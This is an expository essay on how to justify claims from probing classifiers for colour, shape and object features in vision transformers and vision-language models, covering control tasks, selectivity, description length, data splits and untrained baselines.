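# Justifying Probes for Colour, Shape and Object Features in Multimodal Models

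## What a probe measures and what may be claimed from it

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a neural network's input from the network's activations, which are the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. For a network that processes photographs, the property might be the pictured object's colour, shape or category. Researchers use probes because they can't identify these properties by looking at the activations. A mid-sized image model, for example, turns one photograph into about two hundred vectors of 768 numbers at every layer.

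When a probe predicts a property well, researchers usually conclude that the network "encodes" or "represents" it. People mean different things by these words, and each meaning needs different evidence. Suppose a researcher labels photographs of single objects "red" or "not red", trains a probe on one layer of a vision model, and finds that it labels 95 per cent of new photographs correctly. Because colour is about the easiest property to probe for, this result is especially easy to misread.

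### The models

The most important architecture here is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied to image classification in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The model cuts an image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of its pixel values, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to give one vector per patch. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 196 patches with 768 pixel values each (16 × 16 × 3 colour channels). The model adds a learned position embedding to each vector and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

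The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version and 32 in the largest. Every layer has two parts. Self-attention computes, for each vector, a weighted mixture drawn from all the vectors in the sequence. A small two-layer network, called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms each vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received. After the last layer, the class token serves as a summary of the whole image.

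Self-attention lets each position draw on the whole image from the first layer on, so the vector at a patch's position soon describes more than that patch. A probe that finds red at one position in layer 6 may be responding to a red object elsewhere in the image.

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents one such model, LLaVA, which has three parts. The vision encoder, a vision transformer taken from CLIP (a model trained to match images with text), turns an image $X$ into vectors $Z$. The projector, a single learned matrix $W$, maps these into the language model's input space: $H = WZ$. The language decoder receives $H$ alongside the embedded words of the question and writes the answer. Liu and colleagues first trained the projector alone, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained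 the projector and decoder together, keeping the encoder fixed throughout. A probe for red on LLaVA's vision encoder therefore measures what CLIP had learned before LLaVA was trained.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats this arrangement as a minimal template. Newer models keep the three parts but connect them in more complicated ways. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL's developers continue to train the encoder, and its projector compresses each two-by-two block of image vectors into one. The model also feeds vectors from several encoder layers into several decoder layers, a mechanism called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three versions of this design by what the later entries add. In the original version they add extra high-resolution crops, while in Qwen's they add the same image grid from other encoder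 depths. In such a model, the image enters the language decoder at several layers. If red becomes easier to decode at some early decoder layer, the decoder may have computed something, or new vectors may have arrived from the encoder.

### The recipe

This kind of probing goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The procedure for the red probe is as follows.

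1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the procedure can change its weights.
2. Run every labelled photograph through it and store the activation vector $h$ at the chosen layer: the class token, say, or the average over all patches.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the stored vectors and their labels, $\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. The matrix $W$ (the probe's own, unrelated to the projector) has one row of weights per label, $b$ holds one constant per label, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.
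4. Score the classifier on photographs that played no part in the fitting.

Fitting the probe means searching for a flat boundary in activation space with the activations from red photographs on one side. This is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so any local minimum is also a global one. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

Their own probes predicted the classes that the network was already learning to predict. In ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the probes' error fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block, with almost no increases between blocks. Some of that fall might come from the size of the vectors, which grow from 256 to 2,048 numbers. But vector size cannot explain all of it, because the error still drops from 77 to 51 per cent over the six blocks where the size stays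 at 1,024.

The method has changed little since. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) applies it to five frozen encoders, with a separate linear probe for each layer. For colour, the held-out photographs show kinds of object that were left out of training, from 708 kinds in all. Object recognition can't be tested this way because the kinds are the labels, so its test set contains new photographs of kinds included in training.

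Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2022), a critical review written for language research, explains that a probe's score depends on the original model, the dataset used to train it, the probe, and the dataset used to train the probe. In Belinkov's example, a score of 87.8 cannot be judged high or low without something to compare it with. He concludes that probing supports relative claims much better than absolute ones. A relative claim might be that red is easier to extract at one layer than at another, or from a model than from its baseline. A probe also tests only the property that the researcher chose beforehand, so a probe for red would not reveal that a layer's main distinction is between matt and shiny surfaces.

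### Why "the information is there" is too weak a claim

Alain and Bengio suggested that inserting probes amounts to asking whether a given part of the model contains any information about some factor. Taken literally, the question has an answer before the experiment starts. The activations at every layer are a function of the pixels, and processing cannot add information about anything outside the data. In symbols, if $Y$ is the label, $X$ the image and $h(X)$ the activations, the data-processing inequality states that

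$$I(Y; h(X)) \le I(Y; X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another. No layer holds more information about redness than the photograph did.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) extended this argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If no two inputs give exactly the same activations, one could in principle recover the input from the activations, and the inequality becomes an equality. They proved this for BERT, a language model, whose vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to photographs unless a layer gives two different pictures identical activations. Information about red is therefore present in the image file, at layer 1 and at layer 12. An above-chance probe does prove that some of this information survives at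 its layer, but hardly anyone doubted that. The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to a camera, which hasn't learned to classify images just because a neural network can classify the pictures it takes.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the best probe for estimating mutual information is the most accurate one, however large. Their own experiment shows that the estimate is still hard to get. They compared BERT with fastText, a fixed table of word vectors, at predicting parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors must carry at least as much information as fastText's, because they determine the word. Yet BERT's estimate was lower in six languages, even though they trained 50 large probes for every estimate and kept the best. With finite data and trainable probes, the estimate partly reflects how *easy* the information is to extract,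 and they ended by asking for a proper definition of ease.

One already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer is able to use. Each predictor $f$ takes either an input $x$ or nothing at all (written $\varnothing$) and returns a probability for every label. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$, given $X$, is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can reach:

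$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right].$$

Usable information is the amount by which access to $X$ lowers that loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

This is ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, and the quantity a linear probe estimates if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers. Suppose half the photographs show red objects. Without the activations, the lowest achievable loss is 1 bit per photograph. If the best linear probe reduces the loss to 0.2 bits, the layer holds 0.8 bits of linearly usable information about red. If only one photograph in ten is red, at most 0.47 bits are available, and a classifier that always answers "not red" is right 90 per cent of the time, so the 95 per cent is only five points above that baseline.

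Usable information violates the data-processing inequality, as it should for this purpose, because computation can create it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds all the information in the plain text but gives a reader with limited computing power nothing until somebody decrypts it. The layers of an image classifier do roughly the same thing as decryption, making information usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may also hold a property in a tangled, nonlinear form, with high total information but little that a simple predictor can use.

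A high probe score means different things for colour and object category. Alain and Bengio shrank the layers of ResNet-50 by averaging each channel over the whole image, which at the input leaves only the average amounts of red, green and blue. These averages are nearly useless for telling a thousand kinds of object apart, hence the 99 per cent error, but they may be almost enough to decide whether a large object on a plain background is red. A linear probe's success on category at a late layer is therefore evidence of a good deal of computation in between. Much of the usable information about colour was already in the input, so a high score at a late layer may only mean that the network has not destroyed it.

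### Why linear probes, and what they miss

Most of the studies discussed here restrict $\mathcal{V}$ to linear classifiers, partly because they are convenient to fit. A linear probe also has less capacity to learn the task itself. When the Stanford NLP Group gave probes arbitrary labels that they could only memorise, small neural networks did this considerably better than linear ones. Another reason is that the next layer begins by multiplying the vector by matrices, so a property that a linear probe can extract is one that the next layer could also extract with little computation. Pimentel and colleagues prefer large probes but grant that simple ones may reveal this kind of structure.

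A failed linear probe proves very little, because the activations may encode the property in a form the probe cannot read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases from language models: days of the week around a circle, numbers along a spiral, and positions in a sequence on concentric shells. Hue is naturally circular too. A red/not-red probe would work on a circular code, since a single flat cut can separate the red arc from the rest. A linear probe trained to predict hue as a number from 0 to 360 would fail at red, where the scale jumps from 360 back to 0. If hues were encoded on nested shells, even a yes-or-no probe would fail for the innermost shell, because no flat cut can isolate it.

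A linear probe can score poorly because its labels don't match the distinctions encoded in the model's activations. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. The first result alone might have suggested that the model has no linear representation of the board. A colour probe could mislead in the same way if its labels follow English colour names but the model's activations divide the spectrum at different points.

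### What counts as a low-level or an object-level feature

A low-level feature, such as brightness, colour or texture, can be computed from local pixel values, while an object-level feature belongs to a whole object. The distinction is a matter of degree. *Which Visual Features Impact the Performance of Target Task in Self-supervised Learning?* (Oleszkiewicz, Basaj et al., 2022) takes six features, ordered by level, from David Marr's computational theory of vision. Brightness, colour, texture and lines belong to Marr's "primal sketch", two-dimensional shape belongs to the stage above it, and three-dimensional form belongs to the top stage.

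Texture and shape are harder to classify as local features than colour is. A single pixel can be red, whereas a texture such as fur is a pattern over a neighbourhood, so it is still local but needs a wider window. The edges that make up a shape's outline are local too, but recognising the outline requires working out which edges belong together, and that is already a step towards identifying the object. Real image fragments can also fit more than one feature. When Oleszkiewicz and colleagues asked 97 volunteers to rate groups of image fragments on the six features, the raters mostly assigned a group of grass fragments to both colour and texture.

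Whether "red" is a low-level feature depends on the label. "This patch is mostly red" is low-level, but "the mug is red" is higher-level, because a photograph of a red mug on a green tablecloth can have much the same average colour as one of a green mug on a red tablecloth. To tell them apart, a probe needs activations that tie the colour to the mug. The task is easier when the backgrounds are plain grey, because the two labels then coincide and the probe can succeed by detecting only whether the patch is mostly red.

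"Object-level" covers three senses that the literature tends to conflate: category, individual identity and grouping. Two identical red mugs side by side on a table illustrate the difference. A probe for category must give the same answer for each, since both are mugs. Testing for individual identity means checking whether the mug in this photograph is the same one as in yesterday's photograph, taken from another angle. Grouping concerns whether regions within one image, such as a patch of handle and a patch of rim, belong to the same mug. A probe for grouping takes pairs of patch vectors as input, so it cannot work from a single summary vector for the image.

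Success in one sense does not imply success in the others. For example, a classifier can label a picture "zebra" from a small patch of stripes, without separating the animals from the background or telling one zebra from another.

### Four claims behind one accuracy figure

Researchers often use a figure like the 95 per cent in the earlier example to support four claims at once: that red is decodable at this layer, that training made it so, that the probe responds to red and not to something correlated with red, and that the model uses the information.

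A probe's accuracy can support the modest claim that a property is decodable, provided the conditions are stated. According to the Stanford NLP Group, the claim is that the activations predict the property better than some baseline does, on held-out examples, for a particular family of probes trained in a particular way on a particular dataset. Without the baseline, even this claim is unsupported. If 90 per cent of the photographs in a set are not red, for example, a probe can reach 90 per cent accuracy by always answering "not red".

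Showing that training put red in a model's representations requires a comparison with an untrained copy of the same architecture, because random layers can already make information easier for a probe to read. When Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before training, the probes' test error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across its random layers. The relevant figure is therefore the gap in probe performance between the trained and untrained models. For colour, there is good reason to expect a small gap, because the pixel values already contain much of the answer.

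Accuracy does not establish that the probe tracks red in particular. Klein (2026) gives a short proof in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let $T$ be 1 for red objects and 0 for others, and let $N$ be 1 for fruit and 0 for everything else. One score equals $T$, and a second, mixed score equals $T + 0.5N$. The mixed score is 1 for a red car, 1.5 for a strawberry, 0.5 for a lime and 0 for a grey car. Every red object still ranks above every object that is not red, so both scores separate the classes perfectly. But replacing the grey car with a lime, which is also not red, raises the mixed score half as much as painting the car red would.

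The experiments behind the argument use text. Klein trained many linear probes on two language models and then edited the input so that only the unwanted attribute changed. In a test with biographies of surgeons and nurses, 65 probes on one model were statistically as accurate as the best. Changing the subject's gender shifted these probes' "occupation" scores by 9 to 42 per cent of the distance between the two professions. The effect came mainly from the probes' training data. When Klein balanced the attributes, most of the systematic shift vanished, and when he correlated a harmless attribute (writing in the first person) with the target, the probes became sensitive to that too. The arithmetic also applies to images, although the percentages can't be assumed to, and photographs of red things contain many candidates for $N$, such as fruit, fire engines and warm evening light.

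A probe cannot show whether the model *uses* red, because that depends on what happens after the probed layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a layer can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues provide some direct evidence from vision that how well a probe detects a pattern can differ from how much the pattern matters to later computation. They took four image models trained without labels and measured how well probes could detect each of 50 recurring visual patterns. They then removed the linear trace of a pattern from the activations and measured how much accuracy a classifier trained on those activations lost. The correlation between the two measurements ranged from 0.14 to 0.52 across the models. In one of them, SimCLR v2, patterns of line and patterns of three-dimensional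 form were about equally decodable, but removing five form patterns lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and removing five line patterns lowered it by 1.7. These differences are small and the method removes only linear traces, so the exact ranking of features is not very reliable. The weak correlation still makes it hard to infer use from a probe's accuracy. To find out whether a model relies on red, a researcher has to change the activations, by removing the red direction or steering along it, and see whether the output changes.

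## Tests of the probe: random labels, control tasks and data splits

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from its own learning rather than from how the model arranges its activations. In the Stanford NLP Group's example, an invented language has three parts of speech, but the model's activations separate its words into only two groups. If the activations also identify each word, a probe can memorise each word's part of speech. Its high accuracy then suggests that the model distinguishes all three parts of speech, although that distinction comes from the labels. Similarly, a probe trained on labelled photographs of bananas can learn that bananas are yellow from activations that group bananas together but do not group yellow things together.

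### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect by giving probes a task that the model could not have learned beforehand. They used ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context, and a standard collection of annotated English sentences. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition throughout. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, which kept the mix of labels similar.

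ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because they are arbitrary. A probe can still memorise them, because they are fixed for each word, provided that the activations show which word a vector belongs to. For words missing from the training data it can only guess. The highest attainable control accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

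$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

They ran the same comparison on a second task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word grammatically depends on. The control task for this attached each word type to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. For pairs of words, the bilinear probe in the table below is the counterpart of a linear probe. All scores are percentages for ELMo's first layer, with the default settings.

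| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Grammatical dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Grammatical dependency | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

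The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the MLPs learn random tags nearly as well as real ones. Their 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo organises grammar. The linear probe memorises less, but it still reaches 71.2 per cent on random tags, which is high for a type of probe that people often choose because they think it is too simple to memorise.

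Only some forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier fits its training data, helped. Shrinking the one-layer MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 cut its control accuracy from 92.8 to 80.6 per cent and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Smaller training sets and a penalty on large weights also raised selectivity in some settings. Dropout, then the most popular method, randomly switches off part of the probe during training. It lowered the two-layer MLP's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4. Researchers usually tune regularisation to close the gap between training and test accuracy, but that gap can't reveal this kind of memorising, because the same words recur in the test sentences and the memorised tags work there too.

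### When accuracy and selectivity disagree

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). They suggest that because the first layer is closer to the input, a probe can identify words more easily there and use their identity as a clue. According to the Stanford NLP Group, this reopens the question of which layer better represents parts of speech but does not settle it.

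Selectivity can't answer that question because control accuracy depends both on how much the probe can memorise and on how clearly the layer encodes word identity. Preserving word identity may be useful to the model, but subtracting the control score penalises the layer for it. A colour probe would have the same problem with a vision layer that distinguishes bananas from lemons very well.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity and another test gave opposite results for a probe built by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison.

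Pimentel and colleagues object to the control task because it gives "love" a single tag, although English uses the word as both noun and verb, and because the ideal solver would just memorise tags and guess the most common one for unfamiliar words. They instead propose control functions, where a researcher applies some function to the activations and measures how much information about the property disappears. Belinkov reports that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments. He also points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build one for a whole sentence, and the same difficulty applies to photographs.

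### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to somebody who already has the activations. In their online code, sender and receiver agree on a type of probe and divide the $n$ examples into blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predicted probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. The total length is

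$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $x$ stands for activations, $y$ for labels, and $\theta_i$ for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. A label to which the probe gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label to which it gives 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits.

Suppose 1,000 photographs are labelled "red" or "not red" and split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first 100 labels take one bit each, or 100 bits. On one layer, a probe trained on the first 100 photographs encodes the next 300 labels at 0.5 bits each, and a probe trained on the first 400 encodes the last 600 at 0.2 bits each. The total is 100 + 150 + 120 = 370 bits. On another layer, the probe trained on 100 photographs uses 0.9 bits per label and the probe trained on 400 again uses 0.2, so the total is 490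 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the second layer's total is higher because its probe needs more data to perform that well.

Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a two-layer MLP. On ELMo's embedding layer, which gives each word a vector regardless of context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7). The description length, as expected, was greater for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173). A second kind of code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and prunes the unnecessary ones, gave 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

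The disagreement over ELMo's layers remained. Description length favours the first layer (96 kilobits against 115 for the second), while the selectivity of the same probe favours the second. Description length was more stable than accuracy, which ranked the two layers differently depending on the random seed. But it isn't necessarily a purer measure of grammar, because easy access to word identity can also shorten the code. The method is still used on language models, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

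### Shuffling labels image by image

The obvious way to transfer control tasks to vision is to give every photograph a random label. This produces a different and much weaker test, because words recur between training and test data and photographs normally do not. Let $y$ be the random label of a held-out photograph, drawn evenly from $K$ options, and let $\hat{y}$ be the probe's prediction. Nothing in the training data bears on $y$, so

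$$P(\hat{y} = y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\hat{y}=k)\,P(y=k) = \frac{1}{K}.$$

The formula does not include the probe's size, so a network that has memorised every training label scores the same on average as a linear probe. Hewitt and Liang distinguish the two designs. They assign a random label to each word type, which leaves a structure to learn, whereas assigning one to each example leaves none. Later descriptions sometimes omit this distinction. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, for instance, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs.

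Several recent vision studies use the weaker test, including *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), which probes three stages of a vision-language model and treats poor scores on shuffled labels as support for its probes. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) permuted the training labels of a 1,000-class problem and found test accuracies between 0.02 and 0.20 per cent, where chance is 0.1 per cent. This result doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that its probes do not exploit spurious correlations, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every cue, spurious or genuine. A probe that recognises boats by the surrounding water would also fall to chance if its training labels were shuffled.

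*To See or To Please* (2026) uses the random-label test to address a different objection, that any two sets of inputs are separable in activation space. Its probes distinguished runs in which a vision-language model had received an image from runs in which it had not, with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.99. With random labels on 1,000 runs that all included the image, no layer of three models exceeded 0.53. This result cannot answer the objection, because the objection concerns two different kinds of input and the test randomly divides inputs of one kind.

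Image-level shuffling catches some procedural mistakes. If a researcher has accidentally scored the probe on its training images, or used the labels to select activations before splitting the data, the probe can score well above chance on shuffled labels. The test misses one common form of leakage, in which copies of the same photograph fall on both sides of the split. Memorising one copy helps the probe label the other when the labels are real, but not when shuffling has given each copy its own random label.

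A researcher needs a separate comparison to test for confounding cues. *Excess Separability* (2026), which studies whether language models have already met benchmark questions in training, pairs the random-label task with the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets. For a colour probe, the counterpart might be a classifier that receives only the photograph's average red, green and blue values.

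Some papers that use the weaker test also use "selectivity" in a different sense. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each multiple-choice question about an image a random answer from A to D, and reports selectivity above 25 points at one position in its models and below 10 at another. Since the expected control score is 25 per cent whatever the probe, this is in effect accuracy minus chance. It doesn't measure the probe's capacity to memorise, so it isn't comparable with Hewitt and Liang's 26.0. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this limitation. Accuracy on its control labels stays at chance by construction, and in one comparison selectivity rose by 26.70 points while raw accuracy rose by 26.71.

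Repeated shuffling is more useful for showing how far scores stray from chance by luck. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels ten times for models trained on formal sequence tasks. Where the baseline was 0.5000, the control means stayed between 0.4980 and 0.5020. Ten shuffles are too few for a formal permutation test, since the smallest p-value they can give is 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching a 5 per cent threshold requires at least 19 shuffles.

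### A random colour for every class

Object classes are the nearest visual equivalent of word types because they recur across photographs. For example, *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* uses 708 classes, with up to five photographs of each, and ten colour labels. Suppose a researcher replaces the true colours with one drawn at random for each class, so that every banana is labelled purple and every lemon brown. The outcome depends on how the researcher splits the data.

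A split by image might put four photographs of bananas in the training set and a fifth in the test set. A probe can then succeed by recognising the class and recalling its colour, with a maximum accuracy of 100 per cent for classes with at least two photographs. Even a linear probe has enough parameters to do this. With activations of 768 numbers, it has 769 parameters per colour, including the bias, and only 708 class averages to fit. Unless one average is an exact linear combination of others, some set of weights will produce any assignment of colours to those averages. Accuracy on new photographs then depends on how closely the photographs of each class cluster.

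In a split by class, about 566 classes go into training and the other 142 into the test set. If bananas are only in the test set, for example, the probe has never seen their randomly assigned colour and can only guess. Its expected accuracy is 10 per cent when all colours are equally likely. If the researcher draws colours with their real frequencies, the best strategy is to always answer "white", the label of 99 classes, which gives about 14 per cent. The probe is like the memoriser that Pimentel and colleagues describe, tested only on words it has not seen. The random-colour control is therefore informative only under a split by image, because a split by class already prevents recall.

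The same reasoning applies to claims about a probe trained on the true colours. Suppose the probe scores 80 per cent under a split by image and 75 per cent with random colours. Recall of individual classes could then account for nearly all of its success, and the safe claim is that the activations identify classes well enough for a probe to attach a colour to each. If the probe scored only 30 per cent with random colours, recall would be a poor explanation. Selectivity still wouldn't measure exactly how much of the 80 per cent came from colour, because a probe can recall some classes while relying on a shared pattern for others.

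A score above the baseline under a split by class supports the stronger claim that some pattern common to the yellow things in training extends to kinds of object absent from training. That pattern may not be colour. If many of the yellow training classes are fruit, the probe may label a lemon yellow because it resembles other fruit. To check this, a researcher could hold out all fruit together, or keep the split by class and use a control task that assigns one random colour to each broad group. The same groups appear in training and test even though the classes differ, so the control task can again measure how well a probe could score by memorising.

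Visible colour needs another control, because it can vary within a class. Most strawberries in photos are red and some are green, so a probe could do well by recognising strawberries and guessing red. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether the model will recover the right answer from a given internal state, but success rates vary by position, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the position's success rate but breaks the link between each state and its label. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where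 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

For photographs, the second control would shuffle the visible-colour labels within each class, so that strawberries exchange labels only with other strawberries, and mugs only with other mugs. On average, this shuffle doesn't reduce the accuracy of a probe that only recognises classes, but it does reduce the accuracy of a probe that detects the colour of the particular strawberry. The shuffle is useless for typical colour, because every photograph in a class has the same label.

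Random labels are not a useful control for probes that identify individual object classes. Giving each class its own arbitrary name leaves the task unchanged, because the probe still has to recognise the class. Random labels are useful for broader categories. A probe for "animal", for example, should do better than a probe for an equally large random set of classes. If it doesn't, the activations may distinguish the classes without grouping the animals together.

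The choice of split also affects description length. If each block of the online code mixes photographs from all classes, bananas appear in both early and late blocks, and the code gets shorter because the probe has memorised the colour of the earlier ones. A researcher who wants to measure a colour pattern shared across classes should keep all the photographs of a class in the same block.

### Sample size, intervals and the choice of layer

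The algebra that lets a linear probe fit 708 class averages also applies to single photographs. With 500 training photographs and vectors of 768 numbers, a linear probe can normally fit any labels perfectly, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the vectors encode the labelled feature. The 708-class example has at most about 2,800 training photographs per fold, and a ten-colour probe has 7,690 adjustable values, so fitting it without regularisation would be unwise.

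Researchers usually restrain a probe with an L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ to the training loss to discourage large weights. They should choose $\lambda$ using only the training data, split in the same way as for the final test. If the final test holds out whole classes but tuning holds out only individual images, the chosen penalty may favour recall of classes seen in training. The control probe should get the same penalty as the real one, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, or the difference between their scores will partly reflect different tuning.

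Confidence intervals depend on what counts as one observation. Suppose a colour probe is right 42 per cent of the time. If all 3,540 possible photographs counted separately, the 95 per cent interval would be about ±1.6 points. But five photographs of bananas share a label and much of their appearance, so they aren't five independent tests. With one prediction for each of the 708 classes, the interval is about ±3.6 points. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* makes one prediction per class by averaging the probe's probabilities over the photographs, then computes its intervals from the variation between five folds. The fold scores aren't fully independent, however, because any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their classes.

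Comparing two probes takes more data than many people expect. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, compared probes for verb tense on two kinds of language representation, whose accuracies differed by three to five points in most of their samples. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect the difference with 80 per cent probability, and 4,096 was enough. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the examples on which exactly one probe is right. If $a$ is the number that only the first probe gets right and $b$ the number that only the second does, the statistic is

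$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}.$$

With 708 classes, $a = 60$ and $b = 40$, the statistic is 4, just above the 3.84 required for significance at the 5 per cent level. With $a = 110$ and $b = 90$, the accuracies still differ by 2.8 points, but the statistic is only 2 because the probes disagree more often.

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best one, which favours layers that scored well by chance. If twelve layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would exceed the true accuracy by about three points on average in the 708-class example. Real layers share test photographs and much of their content, so the excess should be smaller. It matters little when the lead over the baseline is 25 points, but it can easily determine which of two similar layers scores higher. To account for this, researchers can repeatedly shuffle the colours between classes,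 refit the probes at all twelve layers, and record the best score each time. They can then check whether the real best score is higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

Choosing the layer on separate data is simpler. *Lost in Read-out* (2026), a study of how vision-language models judge image quality, selects the encoder block by cross-validation on one pool of images and reports the probe's score on others. For Gemma 4 E2B, this procedure chose block 10 of 16. The probe on that block reached a rank correlation of 0.905 on the test images, compared with 0.853 for a probe on the last layer.

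## Colour, shape and texture in untrained networks and on synthetic images

Control tasks and careful splits limit what a probe can learn from its labels. They don't show whether the model learned the feature during training, because a probe can also predict colour from a network with random weights. A short derivation shows how well a probe can do this at the first step of a vision transformer.

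### Mean colour survives a random first step

A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels is a list of 768 numbers. Call the patches of one image $p_1, \dots, p_N$. Before its first layer, the transformer multiplies each patch by a matrix $E$, then adds a bias $b$ and a position embedding $e_i$. The average of the resulting vectors is

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(E p_i + b + e_i) = E\bar p + c,$$

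where $\bar p$ is the average patch and $c$ is the same for every image.

Suppose $E$ is a 768 by 768 matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution. It has an inverse unless its determinant is exactly zero, and the probability of that is zero. The average patch is then $\bar p = E^{-1}(\bar z - c)$. Let $A$ be the 3 by 768 matrix that averages the 256 red, 256 green and 256 blue values of a patch. The image's mean colour is

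$$m = A\bar p = AE^{-1}\bar z - AE^{-1}c.$$

This is a fixed matrix times $\bar z$, plus a constant, which is the form of a linear probe. A linear probe can therefore recover the mean colour exactly from an untrained model. Each channel has 769 unknowns (768 weights and a constant), so least squares can find them from 769 photographs, provided that the averaged vectors are affinely independent.

The proof also works when the vectors are longer than the patches. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA, for example, turns each patch of 14 by 14 pixels (588 colour values) into a vector of 1,024 numbers. With shorter vectors, exact recovery is generally impossible, but a probe can still come close because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.

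The result is exact only for patch vectors before the first layer. The class token at that point is identical for every image, so a probe on it can't beat the majority baseline. The result isn't proven for deeper layers of an untrained transformer, although each layer adds its output to its input, so the original patch vector remains one term of a sum.

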